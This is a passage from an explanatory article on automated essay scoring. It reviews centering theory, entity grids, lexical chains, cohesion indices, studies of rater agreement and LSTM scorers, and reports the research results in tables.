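|---|---|---|
| Continue | Same as in the previous sentence | Yes |
| Retain | Same as in the previous sentence | No |
| Smooth-Shift | New | Yes |
| Rough-Shift | New | No |

The wandering passage works out like this:

| Sentence | Entities in order of rank | Backward-looking center | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rosa, computer | None | None |
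| 2 | Rosa, computer, sister | Rosa | Continue |
| 3 | doctor, sister | sister | Rough-Shift |
| 4 | hospital, doctor | doctor | Rough-Shift |

Sentence 1 has no backward-looking center, so by the usual convention sentence 2 counts as a Continue. Sentence 3 is connected to the earlier text only through the sister, but its subject is a doctor not mentioned before. Two of the three transitions are Rough-Shifts, a rate of 67%. In the focused version, Rosa is the center of every sentence and the rate is 0%. Unlike average similarity, this measure clearly separates the two versions.

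Eleni Miltsakaki of the University of Pennsylvania and Karen Kukich of ETS tested whether the rate would improve e-rater's scores. Miltsakaki and Kukich, in *The Role of Centering Theory's Rough-Shift in the Teaching and Evaluation*, describe the experiment on 100 GMAT essays, with each paragraph treated separately. They list the grade and Rough-Shift rate of every essay, which gives these averages:

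| Human grade | Essays | Average Rough-Shift rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 23% |
| 5 | 20 | 25% |
| 4 | 20 | 43% |
| 3 | 19 | 54% |
| 2 | 9 | 55% |
| 1 | 10 | 55% |

(Two essays had no transitions to count.) The rate separates strong essays from weak ones but barely distinguishes a 5 from a 6, or a 1 from a 3. Miltsakaki and Kukich then fitted a regression that predicts the human grade from e-rater's score and the Rough-Shift rate:

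$$\text{grade} = 1.46 + 0.80 \times \text{e-rater} - 0.013 \times \text{rate}$$

An essay with a rate of 55% loses about 0.4 points compared with one at 23% and the same e-rater score. The effect was statistically significant. Based on the published sums of squares, the formula explained about 69% of the variation in human grades with e-rater alone and about 72% with both measures. When the researchers predicted each essay's grade from the other essays, the extra measure brought 57% of the predictions closer to the human grade, while the other 43% moved further away or did not change.

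Miltsakaki and Kukich made one of the few direct measurements of what a coherence feature adds to an essay score. They marked by hand which expressions referred to the same thing, because mistakes by a pronoun-resolving program would have distorted the results. They also left the word "I" out of the calculation, because weak writers often told personal stories, which didn't suit the task, and the constant "I" made those essays look highly coherent.

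Of the 211 Rough-Shifts in the essays, 195 had a noun phrase as the preferred center and only 16 had a pronoun. Readers could usually tell who a pronoun referred to, but the students introduced too many topics in a paragraph and developed none of them. A later journal article on the same work, *Evaluation of text coherence for electronic essay scoring systems* (2004), therefore treats frequent Rough-Shifts as a sign of poor topic development. This makes them a closer measure of coherence than shared vocabulary.

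The Rough-Shift rate still depends on how sentences are worded. If the student had ended the wandering passage with "The sister has a new doctor. The doctor works at a hospital," each of these sentences would open with an entity from the one before. Both transitions would be Smooth-Shifts and the Rough-Shift rate would be zero, even though the passage would have strayed just as far from computers.

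Miltsakaki and Kukich also found good essays with high rates of Rough-Shifts, including one that earned a 6 with a rate of 50%. They showed a few selected essays to ETS's writing experts. One expert found a high-scoring essay with many Rough-Shifts coherent because its examples followed a chronological order, which centering doesn't represent.

### The entity grid

Barzilay and Lapata turned the idea behind centering into something that a computer can learn from. Their entity grid has a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing, and each cell records whether the entity is the subject (S), the object (O), in some other role (X) or absent (–). This is the grid for the wandering passage:

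| Sentence | Rosa | computer | sister | doctor | hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | O | – | – | – |
| 2 | S | O | O | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | O | S | – |
| 4 | – | – | – | O | S |

The program reads down each column and counts the transitions from one sentence to the next. Rosa's column gives S to S, S to absent, and absent to absent. Five columns with three transitions each make 15, and dividing each count by 15 gives its frequency. The focused version has only three entities, and so nine transitions:

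| Transition | Wandering | Focused |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to subject | 1/15 = .07 | 3/9 = .33 |
| Object to object | 2/15 = .13 | 3/9 = .33 |
| Absent to subject | 2/15 = .13 | 0 |
| Absent to absent | 5/15 = .33 | 1/9 = .11 |

These frequencies become features for a classifier. Centering theory specifies in advance which transitions are bad, whereas a classifier trained on grids learns from rated texts which patterns go with coherence. The differences here are large and in the expected direction because the focused version keeps the same subject and introduces no others.

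The grid depends heavily on the program identifying each entity correctly. If the program fails to connect "she" with "Rosa", the grid shows Rosa only in the first sentence and lists "she" as a new entity. If the student writes "docter" in sentence 4, the grid records another new entity there instead of the doctor. Essays also cause a problem that the newspaper articles in the original experiments did not. If a student writes, "Computers are good. Computers are fun. Computers are fast. Computers are useful," every transition is from subject to subject, which looks like perfect continuity.

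Burstein, Tetreault and Andreyev (2010), in *Using Entity-Based Features to Model Coherence in Student Essays*, addressed two of these problems. They ran a spelling corrector first, and they added type/token ratios, which divide the number of different words in a given role by the total number of words in that role. In the four sentences about computers, all four subjects are the same word, so the ratio for subjects is 1/4, or 0.25.

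Their data were about 800 essays from the TOEFL, the GRE and ETS's Criterion service for schools. Annotators rated coherence by how easily they could read an essay without stumbling over a confusing sentence. They had trouble agreeing on the middle of a three-point scale, so the researchers merged the top two levels, leaving "low" and "high". The annotators then agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of .68. The programs agreed with the annotators as follows:

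| Essays | E-rater's usual features | Entity grid alone | Best single model with grid and other features | Vote of three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL | .47 | .25 | .60 | .60 |
| GRE | .38 | .12 | .58 | .61 |
| Criterion | .32 | .38 | .44 | .47 |

The second column of figures comes from the version of the grid that had worked best for judging news summaries. This version did worse than e-rater's usual features on both examinations and better only on the school essays. The gains came from combining the grid with other features, such as grammar and spelling errors or the type/token ratios. These gains are substantial but somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many combinations and reported the best. Even when three models voted, they found only about 14 of the 37 Criterion essays that annotators rated low in coherence.

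All of these figures measure agreement with coherence ratings. Yannakoudakis and Briscoe provide a better test for overall grades. They added several coherence measures to an existing scorer for the First Certificate in English (FCE), a Cambridge examination for people learning the language. The measures included counts of pronouns and connectives, the average similarity of neighboring sentences and the entity grid. *Automated assessment of non-native learner essays* (Vajjala, 2016) reports that the highest correlation with human scores was .74 in the group's earlier study and .75 with the coherence features. The test set had only 97 texts, so a difference of .01 could easily be chance.

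The grid remained influential in coherence research. *Multi-Task Learning for Coherence Modeling* (2019) calls Barzilay and Lapata's work pioneering. Researchers later turned to neural networks to learn such patterns.

### Chains of related words

A lexical chain is a series of related words that runs through a text, such as "computer", "laptop" and "screen". The entity grid treats these as three separate things, but a chain can connect them. Somasundaran, Burstein and Chodorow (2014), in *Lexical Chaining for Measuring Discourse Coherence Quality in Test-taker Essays*, build chains from nouns and noun phrases, using a thesaurus that gives each pair of words a similarity score. The program takes each noun in turn and tries to attach it to an existing chain:

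1. It looks through the whole text so far for a repetition or near-repetition (a similarity above 0.8).
2. If it finds none, it looks for a close synonym (above 0.172) in chains no more than six sentences back.
3. If that fails too, it looks for a more loosely related word (above 0.099) in chains no more than three sentences back.
4. A noun that fits nowhere starts a new chain.

In the wandering passage, "computer", "sister" and "doctor" each form a chain of two, and "hospital" may join the "doctor" chain if the pair's thesaurus score is high enough. In the focused passage, "sister" forms a chain of three. Rosa connects the sentences of the focused passage, but she appears in only one link in either passage because the chains include only nouns, which excludes the pronoun "she".

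The program computes 38 features from the chains, such as the number of chains, their average length and the share that contain more than one word. The last of these helps detect essays that keep repeating a word such as "computers", because their chains are long but have no variety. Another 138 features count, for each type of signal word, the chains that start after it, end before it or continue across it. When a paragraph begins with "Secondly", some old chains should end there and new ones should begin. When the signal is "because", at least one chain should continue, since a reason ought to concern the thing it explains. These features come closer to measuring coherence than most because they check whether a connective appears where the subject matter would justify it, although they don't measure whether the reason is a good one.

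Somasundaran and colleagues tested the chains on 876 essays from six writing tasks, with coherence scored from 1 to 4. Pairs of annotators agreed at a QWK of .61, and 63% of the essays got the top score, so there were few badly connected essays to learn from. The chain features predicted the scores better than every earlier set of discourse features, including the entity grid, and better than all of those sets together. But a count of grammar, usage and spelling errors predicted them better than the chains did, as did a single feature that recorded which task the essay came from. The best systems combined chains with other measures, including the error counts. Grammar mistakes make an essay harder to follow, which may explain part of the error counts' success. The overlap among students' writing skills that helped PEG probably explains some of the rest.

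In *Predicting Evaluations of Essay by Computational Graph-Based Features*, Yang, Xin and Cao (2020) tried to solve the problems with both pronouns and synonyms. In 15,000 essays by Chinese eighth graders, their program replaced most pronouns with the nouns they stood for and merged synonyms, so that "computer" and "laptop" became one concept. It then represented each essay as a network of concepts linked by grammatical relations, and measured features such as the distance between concepts. These features predicted human grades significantly better than 72 conventional ones, which included measures of connectives and coherence.

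### Counting cohesive devices

Most of those 72 features came from Coh-Metrix, a tool that researchers at the University of Memphis built to measure how well American school textbooks hold together. It calculates dozens of numbers, including how often a text uses each kind of connective and how many nouns neighboring sentences share. These measure cohesion in almost exactly Halliday and Hasan's sense. Every pair of neighboring sentences in the example passage shares a noun, so both versions get the maximum for that kind of overlap. Neither version contains a connective, but the student could easily raise that count by writing "Therefore a new doctor is treating the sister", which would make the passage worse.

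Cohesion that helps textbook readers doesn't necessarily improve a student's grade. *Enhancing Essay Cohesion Assessment* (Rosa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2010 study in which Crossley and McNamara used Coh-Metrix to examine what human readers respond to. Readers gave lower cohesion ratings to essays with more connectives, pronoun-like references, causal links and overlap between sentences. The best predictors of their ratings were the number of words before the main verb, the variety of the vocabulary and how common the words were. Foltz notes that textbook readers need explicit links most when they know little about the subject. Such links likely didn't raise essay ratings in part because a trained rater needs little help to follow a student's essay on an everyday topic. In results from a later tool, overlap between neighboring paragraphs was associated with higher cohesion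 ratings, but verbs repeated from sentence to sentence were associated with lower ones.

Vajjala compared several of these measures on the same essays. One set had 3,207 TOEFL essays, divided equally among low, medium and high levels, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The other was the FCE set that Yannakoudakis and Briscoe used. The table gives the performance of each group of features on its own:

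| Features | TOEFL: share of essays in the correct level | FCE: correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Essay length | 64.3% | .31 |
| Words shared between sentences | 52.4% | .19 |
| Pronouns and definite articles | 42.0% | .34 |
| Entity grid | 40.5% | .09 |
| Chains of references to one entity | 39.4% | .43 |
| Connectives | 36.0% | .04 |
| All five discourse groups | 59.2% | .55 |
| All features, including vocabulary, grammar and errors | 73.0% | .64 |

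On the TOEFL essays, length alone did better than all the discourse features combined. Connectives did barely better than guessing, even though Vajjala used a tool that distinguishes words that join ideas ("and" between two clauses) from the same words in other uses ("bread and butter"). On the FCE texts, though, the discourse features were the best single group.

In the FCE essays, the strongest group of discourse features described reference chains, which collect every mention of the same person or thing. Average chain length correlated at −.43 with the score, and the correlation hardly changed after Vajjala controlled for text length. Learners who kept referring to the same entity tended to get lower grades, so the FCE result doesn't mean that examiners rewarded continuity. In the TOEFL essays, the correlation was almost zero (−.02). Vajjala suggests that the results differ partly because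 the FCE tasks included letters and stories, while the TOEFL prompts always asked for an opinion.

### Learning from essays that raters marked for cohesion

A researcher can train a program on essays that people have marked for cohesion, instead of deciding in advance which features indicate it. The program then measures cohesion as the raters judged it, including any influence from their overall impression of the essay.

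Rosa and colleagues trained models to predict cohesion marks in two collections of Brazilian Portuguese texts. One has 6,563 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school examination, each marked from 0 to 200, in steps of 40, for the linguistic means the student uses to build an argument. The other has 1,235 stories by schoolchildren, with cohesion marked from 1 to 5. The researchers computed 325 features per text and used them to train ten models. The features included the Portuguese version of Coh-Metrix, 33 measures of connectives and 21 LSA-based measures of similarity between parts of the text. They also trained two versions of BERT, a neural language model that processes each word in the context of the words around it.

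They then combined the models' predictions with item response theory, which test designers use to estimate how able each examinee is and how hard each question is from a table of answers. Here the scoring models take the place of the examinees, and the levels of cohesion take the place of the questions. The theory predicts how well model $i$ will do on level $j$:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{ij}] = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{\delta_j}{1-\delta_j}\right)^{a_j}\left(\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i}\right)^{-a_j}}$$

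$\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the level's difficulty, both between 0 and 1. $a_j$ is how sharply the level separates good models from poor ones. With $a_j = 1$, a model of ability 0.8 has an expected result of 0.8 on a level of difficulty 0.5 and 0.5 on a level of difficulty 0.8.

The researchers fitted this to the models' errors on essays set aside for the purpose, which gave each model an expected error at each level. The expected error defines a range of predictions that the program accepts as support for that level. For a new essay, the program counts how many models support each level and picks the one with the most votes. If two levels tie, the one with the smaller error wins. The results, as agreement with the human marks, were:

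| Method | Exam essays: kappa | Exam essays: QWK | Stories: kappa | Stories: QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result from one feature-based model | .25 | .53 | .30 | .50 |
| BERT | .34 | .64 | .35 | .55 |
| Item response theory, feature-based models | .42 | .58 | .35 | .45 |
| Item response theory, BERT models | .52 | .66 | .44 | .56 |
| Item response theory, all models | .44 | .60 | .36 | .46 |

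Combining the two BERT models greatly improved kappa, so the program gave exactly the right mark more often. QWK, which squares the size of each miss, rose by only about 0.015 on both collections, so large misses remained almost as much of a problem. Adding the ten feature-based models to the BERT models worsened every measure. Even the best QWK, 0.66, is below the usual threshold of 0.70 for practical use.

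The marks also rose with length. The exam essays with no marks for cohesion averaged 225 words, and those with full marks averaged 344. Among the stories, the average rose from 101 words at the lowest level to 230 at the highest. The researchers didn't test a model that used length alone, so it isn't clear how much their 325 features improved on a word count.

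## Why did cohesion and coherence stay marginal?

Researchers had been building measures of cohesion and coherence for almost thirty years by the time Rosa and colleagues trained programs on cohesion marks, but few of these measures ever had much influence on an essay's grade. The best-known complaint about this is in *An automated essay scoring systems*, a systematic review by Ramesh and Sanampudi (2021) in *Artificial Intelligence Review*. They concluded that many systems assess style, few assess content, and none grades an essay on its relevance to the prompt or its coherence.

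Ramesh and Sanampudi searched five databases for papers from 2010 to 2020 and kept those that used artificial intelligence to score essays in English. They excluded surveys and traditional methods, then screened the remaining papers with three yes-or-no questions about quality, which left 62. For each paper they recorded the data, features, scoring technique and measure of agreement. Their verdict therefore describes what researchers built into their programs. They did not test how the programs score incoherent or off-topic essays.

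The verdict is too strong even as a description of what researchers built. ETS tested the entity grid on student essays in 2010 and lexical chains in 2014, Yannakoudakis and Briscoe added coherence measures to an examination scorer in 2012, and e-rater had a coherence feature by 2016. Ramesh and Sanampudi's own list of content-based features includes cohesion between sentences. Researchers had also worked on relevance. Li and Ng cite work from 2010 and 2016 on features that measure how closely an essay matches its prompt, and *Proactive and reactive engagement of artificial intelligence methods for education*, a review of AI in education, lists a system that scores adherence to the prompt as a separate quality.

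The claim that automated essay scoring neglected coherence holds up better in a milder form. Researchers did measure coherence, but mostly in separate experiments on a few hundred essays, and the measures seldom changed the final grade much. *Enhancing graduate students’ evaluative skills through AI-supported collaborative marking* (2026) makes roughly this complaint, that automated scorers do better on surface features than on meaning, reasoning and originality.

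### One grade to predict

Most researchers trained their programs to predict a single holistic score. According to Li and Ng, the usual way to produce a publishable paper had become to propose a sophisticated neural model and show that it beat its competitors on a standard dataset such as ASAP. Validity research also emphasized scores. In *A systematic review of automated writing evaluation systems*, Huawei and Aryadoust (2022) found that most studies focused on whether scores reflect the quality of the essays, while few examined whether the tasks represent the kind of writing the test is meant to assess.

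When the holistic score is the only target, a coherence measure is useful only if it improves the prediction. Suppose that a program's existing score correlates with human grades at $r_1$, a new coherence measure correlates with them at $r_2$, and the two correlate with each other at $r_{12}$. The best weighted sum of the two then explains this share of the variation in grades:

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

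Suppose an existing score has a correlation of .75 with grades, which explains 56.3% of their variation. A crude coherence measure might correlate at .40 with grades and .45 with the existing score, since good writers tend to do well on both. Adding it raises the explained variation to 56.7% and the correlation to .753. Few researchers would keep a complicated component for so small a gain. The gains in actual studies were also small. Miltsakaki and Kukich's hand-marked Rough-Shifts added about three percentage points of explained variance, and Yannakoudakis and Briscoe gained .01 in correlation.

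An accurate coherence measure would help much more. If it correlated at .80 with grades and .60 with the existing score, the two together would explain 75% of the variation in grades. The pursuit of agreement explains why researchers dropped weak coherence measures, but it also gave them a reason to build a strong one.

### Few essays with separate scores

Building a strong measure is easier with essays that people have scored for coherence, and researchers had few of them. These are the main English collections that Li and Ng describe:

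| Corpus | What people scored |
|---|---|
| FCE (2011) | Overall quality, with language errors marked |
| ASAP (2012) | Overall quality; traits for all eight prompts only from 2018, in ASAP++ |
| TOEFL11 (2013) | Low, medium or high proficiency |
| International Corpus of Learner English, a subset | Organization (2010), persuasiveness (2015) and, later, overall quality and more traits, including coherence (2024) |
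| Argument Annotated Essays (2014) | Persuasiveness (2018), strength of thesis (2019) |

ASAP++ covers coherence only as part of a broader trait, and the learner essays did not get separate coherence scores until 2024. Before corpora with trait scores existed, developers had to write rules for each trait by hand. Li and Ng think this is why early systems concentrated on grammar and other surface qualities, which are easier to compute without examples.

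New corpora are slow to build. A researcher can download news articles or tweets in bulk, but several instructors may have to collaborate for years to collect a sizeable set of classroom essays. Trained experts then have to score them, because crowdsourced workers don't score essays reliably, and each additional trait adds to the cost. Li and Ng urge ETS and similar organizations to release more of the essays they hold.

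Scarce labels only partly explain why cohesion and coherence stayed marginal. ETS had both the essays and the annotators, yet its coherence-rated sets still contained only hundreds of essays. Li and Ng report that content-based traits remain hard to score even with labeled data. Rosa and colleagues had 6,563 examination essays with cohesion marks, and their best program still fell short of the usual threshold for agreement.

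### Raters agree less about coherence

Human scores for coherence are also less consistent than scores for most other qualities. Crossley and McNamara (2010), in *Cohesion, Coherence, and Expert Evaluations of Writing Proficiency*, published agreement figures trait by trait. They collected 184 argumentative essays of 500 to 1,000 words from freshmen at Mississippi State University, who wrote them outside class without a time limit. Two experienced composition teachers gave each essay a holistic score and 14 trait scores, all from 1 to 6. The teachers had first practiced on 20 essays until their scores correlated at .50 or better on every trait, but on the real essays they often agreed less than that:

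| Trait | Correlation between the two raters | Correlation with the holistic score |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and ease of understanding | .37 | .80 |
| Relevance | .31 | .71 |
| Cohesion (connection of ideas within and between paragraphs) | .31 | .65 |
| Clear division into parts | .65 | .63 |
| Evidence for each point | .40 | .63 |
| Grammar, spelling and punctuation | .60 | .59 |
| Thesis statement | .51 | .55 |
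| Holistic score | .53 | |

In the last column, which comes from 123 of the essays, coherence appears to be the most important quality. It alone accounted for 65% of the variation in holistic scores. But the three traits most closely tied to the holistic score are among those on which the raters agreed least.

Low agreement between raters limits how accurate a program can appear. By the ceiling that applies to holistic scores, a program that gave every essay its true coherence score would correlate with any one of these raters at only √.37, or .61. An equally accurate program for grammar would reach .77. The coherence program would miss the customary threshold of .70, and its developers might well have abandoned it.

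The figures also suggest that the raters didn't score coherence independently of everything else. Averaging two raters who correlate at $r$ gives a score with a reliability of $2r/(1+r)$, which is .54 for coherence and .70 for the holistic score. If the raters' errors on the two scales were unrelated, the two averages could correlate at no more than √(.54 × .70) = .61, but they correlated at .80. A third rater settled the largest disagreements, which would raise the limit somewhat, but the gap is wide. Each teacher's overall opinion of an essay probably influenced the coherence score, or the reverse. A program trained on such scores partly learns the overall grade, which may be one reason a count of language errors predicted coherence ratings so well in Somasundaran and colleagues' experiments.

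Other groups of raters agreed more closely. In a later study by the same researchers, agreement on cohesion was .59, or .73 once an outside expert had settled the larger disagreements, compared with .80 on the holistic score. Somasundaran and colleagues' annotators agreed on coherence at a QWK of .61. Teachers in Page's early work already agreed less on organization than on mechanics. The reliabilities Page published for eight teachers, .75 for organization and .85 for mechanics, imply that two individual teachers would have correlated at about .27 and .41. Raters can agree well on clearly visible structure, and the Mississippi raters agreed slightly more on the division into parts than on grammar. It is harder for two people to agree on whether one idea follows from another.

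### Good essays don't have more links

Developers who wanted a simple measure of coherence usually counted cohesive devices, assuming that well-connected essays contain more of them. McNamara, Crossley and McCarthy (2010), in *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, tested this on 120 argumentative essays by undergraduates, which expert raters had scored from 1 to 6. The researchers divided the essays into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and used Coh-Metrix to compute 26 indices of cohesion, including word overlap and connectives. None of the indices differed between the groups or correlated with the scores. Higher scores were instead associated with features that make a text harder to read, such as rare words.

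A holistic score might hide an effect on coherence, so Crossley and McNamara looked for one in the coherence ratings of the 184 essays. About 100 of these had also been in the earlier study, though with different raters. This is the study that Rosa and colleagues summarize, and these were the strongest correlations:

| Index | Correlation with rated coherence |
|---|---|
| References back to earlier sentences, such as pronouns | −.35 |
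| Causal words relative to causal verbs | −.26 |
| Temporal connectives | −.24 |
| Conjunctions that introduce a reason | −.21 |
| Content words shared between sentences | −.19 |
| Subordinating conjunctions, such as "until" and "though" | +.24 |

Crossley and McNamara think the one positive correlation, for subordinating conjunctions, was a sign of complex sentences. The correlations are modest. The strongest explains about 12% of the variation, and with so many indices tested, one or two may be due to chance. But they do not support the idea that raters find an essay coherent because it has many explicit links.

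Crossley and McNamara's explanation, like Foltz's point about textbooks, is that explicit links mainly help readers who know little about the subject. A chemist who reads "The solution was saturated. Crystals formed." supplies the missing "so" without noticing, while a beginner needs the writer to state it. In experiments, knowledgeable readers sometimes did better when links were missing, because supplying them made the readers connect the text to what they already knew. Essay raters read about familiar subjects such as television, so they are like the chemist and may find an essay that spells out every connection labored.

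Another possible explanation concerns writers instead of readers. Young writers join sentences with pronouns and connectives, but from about eighth grade they use fewer of them, and the decline continues through high school and beyond. Mature writers rely more on the order of their ideas and on themes that run across paragraphs. A high count of explicit links may therefore indicate a less experienced writer, even if no individual link does any harm.

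### What happens when someone adds the links

To separate these explanations, someone has to change the links in an essay while keeping the writer the same. Crossley and McNamara (2016), in *Say more and be more coherent*, did so. They had 35 freshmen each write two persuasive essays in 25 minutes apiece, then gave them 15 more minutes per essay to add at least two paragraphs of examples. An expert made a more cohesive version of both the short and the long essays by repeating key words across sentences and paragraphs and by spelling out what a vague "this" or "that" referred to. That produced 280 essays in four versions. Twelve composition teachers rated them without knowing which version they were reading, and no group of raters saw two versions of the same essay:

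| Version | Holistic score (1–6) | Coherence rating (1–6) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.47 | 3.47 |
| Student added paragraphs | 2.91 | 3.71 |
| Expert added links | 2.81 | 3.85 |
| Both | 3.02 | 3.88 |

The expert's links raised the grade of a short essay by about a third of a point, nearly as much as two extra paragraphs did. On essays the students had already lengthened, the links added only 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. Still, expert raters clearly did not dislike explicit links, so the writers' experience is the more convincing explanation for the negative correlations in ordinary essays. But the expert placed the links with more skill than most students would and did not add connectives, so the experiment can't show whether an extra "therefore" would have helped.

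Across the 280 essays, word overlap between neighboring sentences correlated at only .12 with the holistic score, while overlap between paragraphs correlated at .49. Length probably accounts for part of the second correlation, because essays with more paragraphs also had more overlap between paragraphs. But Crossley and McNamara had also found, in 2011, that essays whose opening, middle and final paragraphs were similar in meaning tended to get higher coherence ratings.

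The evidence on connectives is less settled. Crossley, Kyle and McNamara (2015), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, summarize studies of native speakers and learners of English. In each group, an older study found more cohesive devices in better essays, while more recent work found fewer. Differences in the writers' age and task may account for some of the disagreement, since a connective that shows progress in a ten-year-old's story may look mechanical in a freshman's argument.

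These results make it hard to choose a weight for links between sentences in a scoring formula. A regression on ordinary essays will give them a weight near zero or below it, as it did for connectives in PEG, because students who use many links tend to write worse. That weight is sound for predicting scores but gives students bad guidance, since adding a missing link can improve an essay and still lower its score. If the designer gives connectives a positive weight instead, students can earn points with the "however, accordingly, therefore" of Bruffee's placement essays. The weight would also depend on the age of the writers used to set it. The ASAP students were in grades 7 to 10, roughly the years when the use of explicit links begins to change.

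Links between paragraphs seem safer to reward. But the released ASAP files do not preserve the essays' paragraph breaks, so researchers could not properly test this most promising measure of cohesion on the corpus they used most.

### Scoring connection directly

Recent researchers have tried to build cohesion and coherence into the scorer itself, as in Rosa and colleagues' 2025 work on cohesion marks. *Rubric-Relational Discourse Modeling with Counterfactual Explainability for Multi-Trait Automated Essay Scoring* (Sreedevi, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns each sentence into a vector with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and then runs a second network over the vectors in sentence order, forward and backward. Unlike a bag of words, this design can in principle respond when sentences are out of order. A separate component for each rubric criterion then produces a trait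 score, and the program combines these into a holistic score.

Sreedevi and colleagues report a QWK of 0.86 for the holistic score, higher than the neural models they compared it with achieved. For individual traits, they highlight F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.89 for content and 0.87 for grammar, but none for coherence, which the sentence-order network is supposed to capture.

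The holistic figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The essays come from a 2024 contest, Automated Essay Scoring 2.0, in which scores run from 1 to 6. Sreedevi and colleagues report a root mean square error of 1.41, or a mean squared error of 1.99. A QWK of 0.86 means that this error is 14% of the mean squared error expected by chance, so the chance figure would have to be about 14.2. It would be only about 12.5 even if half the essays had earned a 1 and the other half a 6. Either the researchers measured the error on a different scale or one of the numbers is wrong. The contest data also have only one overall score per essay, so they contain no human judgments of coherence against which to check the new component.

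## What did LSTM networks learn without hand-made features?

Rough-Shifts, entity grids and lexical chains all began with a researcher's idea of what a well-connected text looks like. In 2016 several groups instead gave a neural network the words of each essay in order, along with the human grade, and let training find whatever helped predict the grade. Such a network could in principle learn how sentences connect, but it could also rely on length, spelling and vocabulary, and nobody could tell from its weights which of these it had learned to use.

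### Words as lists of numbers

A neural network takes numbers as input, so each word must first be turned into a word embedding, a list of perhaps 50 to 300 numbers. As in latent semantic analysis, words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, but the program learns the lists by training on a guessing task. *Automatic Text Scoring Using Neural Networks* (Alikaniotis, Yannakoudakis and Rei, 2016) builds on a method that takes a short stretch of real text and replaces one word at random. "People use a computer to write letters" might become "people use a giraffe to write letters". A small network rates both versions, and training adjusts the embeddings until the real one rates at least a point higher. "Computer" and "laptop" fit in the same places, so they end up with similar numbers.

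A program can learn embeddings from billions of words of ungraded text and then adjust them on a few thousand graded essays, so it starts with some information about words that rarely occur in the essays.

### A memory that each word updates

Embeddings alone say nothing about order. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, processes a text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. At word $t$, with embedding $x_t$, it computes

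$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)\\
c_t &= f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
h_t &= o_t \circ \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $c_t$ is the memory and $h_t$ is the state, the part of the memory that the rest of the network can use. The network learns the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$ during training. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

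The forget gate $f_t$ sets the fraction of each old memory entry that is kept. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate content $\tilde{c}_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the updated memory passes into the state. Suppose an old memory entry is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.6. The new entry is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.02. With an output gate of 0.7, the state is 0.7 × tanh(1.02) ≈ 0.54.

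Simpler recurrent networks rewrite their whole memory at every word, so it is hard to train them to connect a grade to something hundreds of words earlier. An LSTM can keep a memory entry almost unchanged by holding its forget gate near 1.

### From the words to a grade

Kaveh Taghipour and Hwee Tou Ng built the scorer that later researchers most often compared theirs with, in *A Neural Approach to Automated Essay Scoring* (2016). It has five layers:

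1. The embedding layer looks up each word's list of numbers. It knows only the 4,000 most frequent words in the training essays, and all other words share one "unknown" embedding.
2. An optional convolution layer slides a small set of weights, or filter, along the text and computes one number for each short window of words. A filter five words wide could learn to respond to "so as you can see".
3. The LSTM produces a state $h_t$ for every word.
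4. A mean-over-time layer averages the states of all $T$ words: $m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$.
5. The output layer computes $\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot m + b)$, a number between 0 and 1, which the program stretches to the prompt's scale.

On the computer-letter prompt, where the two raters' scores add up to between 2 and 12, an output of 0.4 means a grade of 6. If the human total was 7, or 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, the squared error is 0.01. Each prompt has its own network, and training adjusts all of that network's weights, including the embeddings, to reduce the average squared error over the graded essays.

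The first layer blurs the difference between uncommon words and spelling errors, both of which Page's formula used. With a vocabulary of 4,000 words, a well-chosen rare word and a misspelling that occurs once become the same unknown symbol.

### The contest with EASE

Taghipour and Ng compared their networks with EASE (the Enhanced AI Scoring Engine), an open-source program that had come third in the public ASAP contest. Dong and Zhang (2016), in *Automatic Features for Essay Scoring*, list what it measures: length in characters, words and sentences; unusual sequences of parts of speech; words from the prompt and their synonyms; and the 201 words and word pairs that best separate above-average essays from the rest. A regression turns these into a grade. The results, as Liu, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning*, reprint them, were these QWK values:

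| Prompt | EASE, better version | Convolution | LSTM | Convolution and LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .761 | .804 | .808 | .821 |
| 2 | .606 | .656 | .697 | .688 |
| 3 | .621 | .637 | .689 | .694 |
| 4 | .742 | .762 | .805 | .805 |
| 5 | .784 | .752 | .818 | .807 |
| 6 | .775 | .765 | .827 | .819 |
| 7 | .730 | .750 | .811 | .808 |
| 8 | .617 | .680 | .598 | .644 |
| Average | .705 | .726 | .756 | .761 |

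The neural figures come from combining ten networks of each kind, trained from different random starting weights. The last column combines all twenty. Among single networks, the LSTM without the convolution layer did best.

The LSTM beat EASE on every prompt except the eighth, which has the fewest and longest essays. Dong and Zhang report an average agreement of .754 between two human raters, which the combined networks slightly exceeded. The size of the lead over EASE is less certain, because EASE's features reached .725 with Dong and Zhang's preparation of the same data, and a single LSTM later reached .742 in another group's comparison.

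The comparison with EASE shows that a network given only words and grades could match or beat a program with hand-selected features. It doesn't show that the LSTM measured how sentences connect, because EASE has no such measure.

### Why the average weakens order

This scorer averages its states, and an average doesn't depend on order, so word order can affect the grade only because each state depends partly on the words before it. How much word order matters therefore depends on how long the memory lasts.

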